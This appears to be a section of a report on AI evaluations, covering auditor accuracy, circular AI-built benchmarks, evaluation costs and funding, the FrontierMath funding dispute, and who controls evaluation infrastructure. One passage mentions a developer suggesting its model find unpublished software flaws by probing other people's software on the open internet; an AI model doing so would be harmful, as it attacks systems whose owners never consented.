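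An auditor misses some faulty tasks and flags some sound ones, so the share of tasks it flags can differ from the share that are faulty. Suppose an auditor flags 90% of faulty tasks and 10% of sound ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with 250 faulty ones, it flags 225 faulty tasks and 75 sound ones, so 75% of its flags are right. If only 50 tasks are faulty, it flags 45 of those and 95 sound ones, so only 32% of its flags are right. A builder can measure how often an auditor flags faulty tasks and sound ones by taking carefully checked tasks, planting faults in some of them, and seeing which ones the auditor flags.

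### When people and AI auditors disagree

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers reported weak tests more often than the AI agents and researcher did. According to NeuronFeed, the engineers also often found several faults in the same task. Perhaps agents are better at noticing that a task's description contradicts a test, since both are in the files, than at imagining a wrong program that would pass every test.

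*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers' judgments of whether a benchmark had correctly graded each of 104 attempts by agents that operate a computer. Two groups of people agreed with each other on 85.6% of the attempts, while human and AI reviewers agreed on 76.0% to 81.7%. After correcting for chance agreement, the gap was wider, with a kappa of 0.59 between the human groups and 0.19 to 0.32 between human and AI reviewers. The sample deliberately included every disagreement involving the AI reviewers, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher.

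People can agree much better than this when the categories are clear. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, reviewers classified errors in a sample of 50 columns. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and 0.76 when they had to choose among 14 detailed categories. The hardest decision was whether a description was unclear or just allowed several valid formats.

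A disagreement between a person and an AI auditor may mean that nobody has defined precisely enough what counts as a fault. The evaluation's builder should do this before the audit, for example by writing down how much a programmer may reasonably infer from a bug report. An expert can then settle the remaining disagreements.

### The circularity objection

If AI models write a test, check it and then take it, a mistake they share may go undetected. Suppose the model that writes a chemistry question has learned a false claim and uses it as the reference answer. An auditor model that learned the same claim approves the question, and most of the tested models get credit for repeating it. A better model loses a point for giving the true answer. The models' agreement then looks like further evidence that the reference answer is right.

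The harm grows if a developer uses the scores to decide how to change the next model, because each round of changes favours models that share the mistake. Zhang and colleagues present their experiment as a step towards AI systems that build evaluations and use them to improve themselves.

A builder's questions might also favour its own family of models. Zheng and colleagues checked for this in computer science. GPT models did 2.6 points better on questions written by their own family than on other questions, but Claude models did 9.1 points worse and Qwen models 3.1 points worse. These gaps don't show a general advantage, though they aren't a clean measure of favouritism because some families may write harder questions. EvalResearchBench could have the same problem, since Astra, Sol and Kimi K3 were among both the builders and the tested models.

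People can check a random sample of the tasks, including ones that the AI auditor passed, but the value of the sample depends heavily on how well they check it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two people reviewed 146 questions and agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a question had a fatal flaw. But of the five questions that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only one. Crowd workers estimated that 5% of AutoBencher's questions had errors. FrontierMath's first review also produced a figure of 5%, and a later review found far more errors. A sample is much better evidence if experts solve the questions without seeing the answers.

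**Answers from outside the model.** In AutoBencher, the model that writes the questions gets information that the tested models don't. For mathematics, it writes Python code that calculates the answer, and for history, it works from Wikipedia articles. This lets it write questions that it couldn't answer unaided, and makes the answers depend less on its own knowledge. Astra similarly ran programs in EvalResearchBench to find out what they would print. This method makes the answers more reliable, but it doesn't ensure that the questions are well chosen, as DeepSeek's easily graded tasks show.

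AI models from different companies may make different mistakes. When two of them audit the same evaluation, the overlap between their findings can suggest how many faults remain. Suppose one auditor finds 40 real faults, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second auditor found 60% of the faults the first one found, so its 30 are probably about 60% of a total of 50. Together they have found 46, leaving about four. But if both auditors find the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones, the true number left could be far higher. A human expert is less likely than a second AI model to miss the same faults as the first, so pairing a human with an AI auditor should give a more trustworthy estimate.

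These replies concern faults in the questions and answers, but they don't settle who should decide what to measure. In all four main projects, people made most of that decision. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks to imitate, Zheng and colleagues started from existing ones, and Butt and colleagues described the tasks they wanted. Li and colleagues let GPT-4 propose topics but set the rules for which ones counted as important, such as a minimum number of Wikipedia page views. An agent could draft a definition of fair advice for the hiring company described in the section on validity, but the company's managers would still have to decide whether it covered the harms they were worried about.

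## What evaluations cost, who pays, and why the work goes unfunded

An AI agent can now build a programming task for less than a dollar. But experts still have to check the task, and people have to attempt it if the evaluator wants a human baseline. Building an evaluation is a one-time cost, apart from repairs, while running it costs money for every model and every repeat.

### The cost of running an evaluation

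The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests agents with shared scaffolds and records the cost of each test. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), its 21,730 agent runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. Running one agent on all of GAIA cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and scaffold. More expensive agents didn't reliably score higher. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

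HAL tested each combination once. Eight repeats would have cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents are inconsistent. On tau-bench, the success rate can fall from 60% for a single attempt to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight attempts. Running one agent once on PaperBench costs about $9,500, so running six agents three times each would cost about $171,000.

Evaluators can make question-and-answer benchmarks 100 to 200 times cheaper by using a small sample of the questions, and the ranking of models stays nearly the same. Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink. Keeping only the tasks with historical pass rates of 30% to 70% cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. No general method exists for cutting the cost of benchmarks that require training a model as part of the test. One such benchmark, The Well, is a collection of scientific simulation data. Training one model on it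 takes 12 hours on a high-end chip, and a full evaluation requires 80 such training runs.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's results on GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a set of competition mathematics problems. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once. For example, if computing gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

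Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose. The evidence on the best models is thin, since only seven models set records on GPQA-Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, the data are too sparse to establish that the price of a given score fell.

Even the lowest of these growth rates would soon exhaust a fixed budget. An evaluator with $9,000 a year could test nine leading models at $1,000 each. If the cost tripled every year, the same budget would pay for three models the next year and one the year after. Gundlach and colleagues think such costs have shifted the work from universities to private firms like Artificial Analysis, which share only part of their data.

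### The cost of building one

The cost of building a benchmark is harder to find, because reports more often give hours of work than money. The $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam came to $200 per final question, not counting the value of co-authorship. METR's first time-horizon study took 2,529 hours of human attempts. For RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research problems, experts made 71 attempts of up to 8 hours each, or at most 568 hours in total.

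Readers of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited Epoch's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. One reader estimated the whole project's cost at between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. OpenAI originally ordered 300, for which the fees alone would have been $90,000 to $300,000.

Some tasks need expensive materials as well as experts. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that a client had asked Chris Canal's evaluation company, EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 40-task benchmark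 would cost $2 million to $4 million, and each would stop being useful for the test as soon as someone published it. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save money but would mean letting a model probe other people's software.

An invented example shows how the hours add up for a more ordinary benchmark of 200 expert tasks.

| Work | Hours |
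|---|---|
| Writing 200 tasks, at 5 hours each | 1,000 |
| Having a second expert solve each task without the answer, at 3 hours each | 600 |
| Having a third expert solve the 28% on which the first two disagree | 168 |
| Measuring a human baseline, with three people on each of 50 tasks | 450 |
| Building the harness and sandbox and doing trial runs | 400 |
| Total | 2,618 |

At $100 an hour, this benchmark would cost about $262,000 to build. If each attempt costs $2 and a model gets five attempts at each task, testing one model costs $2,000. Running costs would overtake the building cost only after 131 models. An organisation that tests a few models a year therefore saves a great deal by reusing someone else's benchmark. Reuse also affects measurement, as described in the section on validity.

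The budget also needs money for upkeep. Replacing a fifth of the tasks and spending 200 hours on the software each year would cost about $55,000.

### Who pays

Developers pay for many of the best-known evaluations. OpenAI built GDPval and PaperBench, and it paid for the human review behind SWE-bench Verified.

Governments pay for testing and for shared tools. The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect and has asked outside groups to propose evaluations. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) tests models and works on measurement standards. Both institutes have also relied on benchmarks that others paid for. The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) says benchmarks funded through its 2023 request for proposals have been used to test leading models before release. Its examples are LAB-Bench, Cybench and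 METR's task families, which the two institutes used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for harder agent benchmarks, research on evaluation methods and better access for outside evaluators. It expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $5 million, over six months to two years. The smallest wouldn't cover the cost of the hypothetical benchmark above. A foundation's priorities also determine what gets built. Open Philanthropy required the new benchmarks to measure abilities relevant to global catastrophes, so a test for biased advice to job applicants wouldn't have qualified.

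Donors often support organisations rather than particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *our funding* lists $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026. Only $70,000 of this was specifically for improving FrontierMath, although general support can also pay for benchmark work. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, the $70,000 was for a tournament to establish a human baseline and for testing whether the benchmark captured what models could do. Epoch also earns money from clients, and its *Work with our experts* lists benchmark development as a service, with FrontierMath as an example.

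Companies that sell expert labour or training data also build benchmarks. Scale AI, for instance, released SWE-Bench Pro and helped create Humanity's Last Exam. Such a company can use a benchmark to advertise its experts to AI developers, who may be its customers. Volunteers do much of the remaining work, including maintaining inspect_evals.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

After approaching several possible funders, Epoch reached an agreement with OpenAI to write 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the main terms in January 2025:

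- OpenAI owns the problems and has the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch holds back.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement publicly.

Epoch asked for this permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but the announcement didn't mention OpenAI. Permission came shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them.

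The LessWrong post drew attention to this in January 2025. Its author reported that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role, although they had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to keep the problems from leaking. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and later added that it could have told them all.

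Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters doubted that anyone could check this. They also pointed out that, even without training on the problems, OpenAI could run the test on many unfinished models and keep the changes that raised the score, which its competitors couldn't do.

The 50 withheld solutions were meant to allow an independent check. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that this was inadequate because OpenAI would still own and see the statements of those 50 problems, so Epoch couldn't test a model on problems that were new to everyone at OpenAI.

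The holdout is also small. If a model is expected to solve 40% of both the 50 holdout problems and the other 250, chance could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points between the two scores. A smaller advantage from OpenAI's access could therefore go unnoticed. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, which has a private holdout of 20 of its 50 problems, according to Epoch AI's *impact report 2025*. That is a larger share, but with so few problems, chance could produce a gap of nearly 30 points.

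No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems. Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that he believed the o3 score was genuine but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model itself. In 2026 an Anthropic model ranked first on the corrected benchmark, so OpenAI's access didn't guarantee it the lead. The clearest harm was to the contributors, some of whom might have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

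### Why a builder spends too little

Esposito and Zhang argue that good benchmarks are scarce because they are public goods. One group can use a public benchmark without leaving less for others, and the builder can't easily charge everyone who benefits. Regulators, customers and rival researchers all gain from a reliable test that somebody else paid for.

In their model, a benchmark costs *I* to build and is worth *V* to society, but the builder captures only a share *α* of that value. The builder therefore maximises *αV* − *I* instead of the net benefit to society, *V* − *I*.

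Suppose spending *I* dollars on an evaluation produces 100√*I* dollars of value. Each extra dollar then adds 50/√*I* dollars of value. Society should keep spending until an extra dollar adds one dollar of value, which happens at *I* = 2,500. A builder who captures 30% of the value gains only 15/√*I* dollars from each extra dollar and stops at *I* = 225.

| Share the builder captures | Builder's spending | Value to society | Value minus spending |
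|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 625 | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| 30% | 225 | 1,500 | 1,275 |
| 10% | 25 | 500 | 475 |

A builder who captures 30% of the value spends only 9% of the best amount, and society loses about half of the possible net gain. The exact figures depend on the square root, but under the model's assumptions the builder always spends too little. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate *α*, which they list as a question for future research, so their model gives a reason to expect a shortfall but can't show its size.

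A company may also pay for a benchmark because a good score on it brings customers. Esposito and Zhang extend the model to a company that tries to influence which tasks a benchmark includes. Suppose the company's AI system scores 80% on coding and 40% on legal work. It would score 60% on a benchmark split equally between the two, but 68% if coding made up 70% of the tasks, so the company would gain 8 points without improving its system. The more the score matters, the stronger the company's incentive to seek this influence. The result could be too many benchmarks that favor their sponsors and too few independent ones.

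They also argue that replacement gets more expensive as models improve, because few experts can write tasks that are still hard enough. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

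The pay data show that harder work pays better, but the model also assumes that costs rise at an increasing rate with difficulty. An expert who earns $100 an hour in a main job might get $105 for an easy task and $133 for a hard one. That increase is modest, and the data don't cover how many more hours a harder benchmark task takes to write. Automation could also lower the cost of some tasks.

micro1 has an interest in the conclusion, and the paper's title page gives no affiliation for either author. Esposito is micro1's chief economist. He and Zhang, who is listed at Harvard, also wrote a companion paper with micro1's chief executive, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, which predicts lasting demand for human evaluation and related work. A company that sells experts' time benefits if governments and AI developers believe that such experts are scarce and underpaid.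 The argument about public goods is standard economics and doesn't depend on micro1's data, but the claim about rising costs needs independent evidence.

### Credit, budgets, time and access

**Academic credit.** Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners for a 2021 paper, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They found that careful work on data earned less recognition than work on models, although poor data caused problems later. The study mainly covered data for building systems rather than evaluating them, and a popular benchmark can now earn its creators many citations. But the credit is mostly for the original release, and a researcher who spends a month correcting reference answers may get no new publication from it. Low credit therefore probably explains poor maintenance better than it explains a lack of new benchmarks.

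If an evaluation's budget covers only the first version, nobody has paid time to investigate complaints or replace solved tasks. Open Philanthropy's typical grants lasted no more than two years, and FrontierMath's errors came to light about 18 months after its announcement, by which time many grants of that kind would have ended. Part of the problem is poor planning rather than a lack of money, since a builder can set aside some of a grant for later repairs.

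Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can make. Suppose an evaluator wants eight attempts at each of 500 tasks, and each attempt takes half an hour. The test takes just over four days with 20 attempts running at a time, but nearly 17 days if the connection allows only five. Testers can't build a new evaluation in the few days they get, so they have to use whatever they have ready.

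Pre-release testing depends on developers being willing to provide their models. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and he blamed this dependence for short testing windows and limited access. The testers' accounts are mostly anonymous and don't show how common these conditions are. Still, the need for developers' permission helps explain why more money alone might not produce more independent testing. A foundation has less reason to spend $1 million on a dangerous-capability test if a developer can prevent outsiders from running it before release.

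### Why private spending doesn't fill the gap

Developers do a lot of AI evaluation, so it may seem odd to say that the work lacks money. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs, more than six times as many as HAL's $40,000 had paid for. Cisco told Axios that it had built its own benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. Developers also create training environments, which are tasks with automatic graders that a model can practise on. These have many of the same parts as an evaluation. Esposito and Zhang say that organisations invest heavily in private testing and human review, but they give no figures.

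This spending fits their model. A company that tests its own product privately captures most of the benefit, so it has good reason to pay. It has much less reason to publish the test, because rivals could use it to improve their models, and future models might train on it. A training environment is even less useful as a public measure of a model trained in it, because the model has already seen its tasks.

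Companies also design private tests to answer their own questions. A developer may measure whether customers like a model's advice without checking whether the advice is worse for some groups. Because companies don't share these tests, several may pay for nearly the same work, and outsiders can't check the results.

### Who controls the design and who controls the infrastructure

People who get money and a role in an evaluation may still be unable to run it themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025. It distinguishes control over design, such as the choice of tasks and scoring, from control over infrastructure, which includes computing, data, funding and access to models. It then assesses how independently the African participants could work.

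| Control of design | Control of infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside institutions, or shared | Outside institutions | 4 | None or minimal in two, not assessed in two |
| African teams | Outside institutions | 3 | Partial |
| African teams | None needed, because no models were run | 2 | Limited to criticism and analysis |
| African teams | Partly African teams | 1 | Partial |
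| African teams | African teams | 2 | High |

African teams designed both AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, and IrokoBench, another benchmark of African languages. AfroBench's team depended on computing credits from two providers, and IrokoBench's on five sources of short-term support. Neither had secured the means to test later models. By contrast, Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips and kept control of its design, data and publication. Independence on a single project can therefore be inexpensive. Computing wasn't always the obstacle to independence. A Barcelona team needed only one consumer-grade graphics card to test models for fetal ultrasound on scans from hospitals in five African countries. African co-authors received credit for collecting images but had no documented part in the design or analysis.

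The same division appears between governments. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international test of AI agents. There is no record of Kenya running any models in that exercise, and it used scoring methods designed by the institutes in charge. Canada also had no documented role in running models in any of the network's three published exercises, so national income doesn't fully explain the pattern. Automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the language skills to spot errors in Kiswahili but little control over the grader.

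The study can't show that controlling infrastructure makes evaluators independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the link follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a foundation grant as money the evaluator controls, at least while it lasts. That seems reasonable for one project, but the foundation can still decline to renew the grant. All 12 projects depended on temporary resources, and none had a permanent team with its own computing and several years of funding.

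### What the proposed remedies would fix

Esposito and Zhang want publicly funded institutes that build and maintain benchmarks, with legal protection from the companies they test. Public funding responds to the public-goods problem because a government can pay for benefits that no single builder captures. They also propose that the institutes recruit and pay elite evaluators, which would help companies like micro1. The joint tests show that public money doesn't automatically spread control, and an institute that relies on voluntary access still has to keep developers willing to cooperate.

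*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that laboratories, universities, auditors and journalists often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks. If four groups each spent $40,000 on identical runs, sharing one complete set of results would save $120,000. The article recommends a common format called Every Eval Ever, to which existing logs can be converted. Its claim that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the techniques for shrinking benchmarks combined is doubtful. Using a result twice halves the cost per use, while the best of those techniques already cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Sharing also doesn't pay for new tasks, and complete logs can expose private ones.

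Adan and colleagues want several years of funding, renewable access to models and the right to publish. They also want each participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This would let Kenya, for example, decide what counts as a harmful answer in Kiswahili and run the test again on the next model. Results would be harder to compare if every institute chose different scoring rules, so a joint test would still need some common tasks.

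**Disclosure** is the cheapest remedy. Esposito and Zhang would make their proposals for open procedures compulsory when a company uses benchmark scores to show regulatory compliance. The company would also have to disclose how the evaluators were paid and when the benchmark was last updated. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the cost of each result, so that readers can tell a better model from one that used more computing. Disclosure makes conflicts of interest easier to spot and helps the next builder plan a realistic budget, but it doesn't provide money.

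A builder who accepts a developer's money can deal with several of these problems in the contract. After FrontierMath, sensible terms would include:

- permission to name the funder, and explain its access, to contributors before they start work
- a written ban on training with the tasks, and a clear rule about using them to compare unfinished models
- a holdout whose questions and answers the funder can't see, with enough tasks to detect a meaningful advantage
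- the right to publish results and corrections without the funder's approval
- a separate budget for repairs, lasting as long as the funder expects to use the scores
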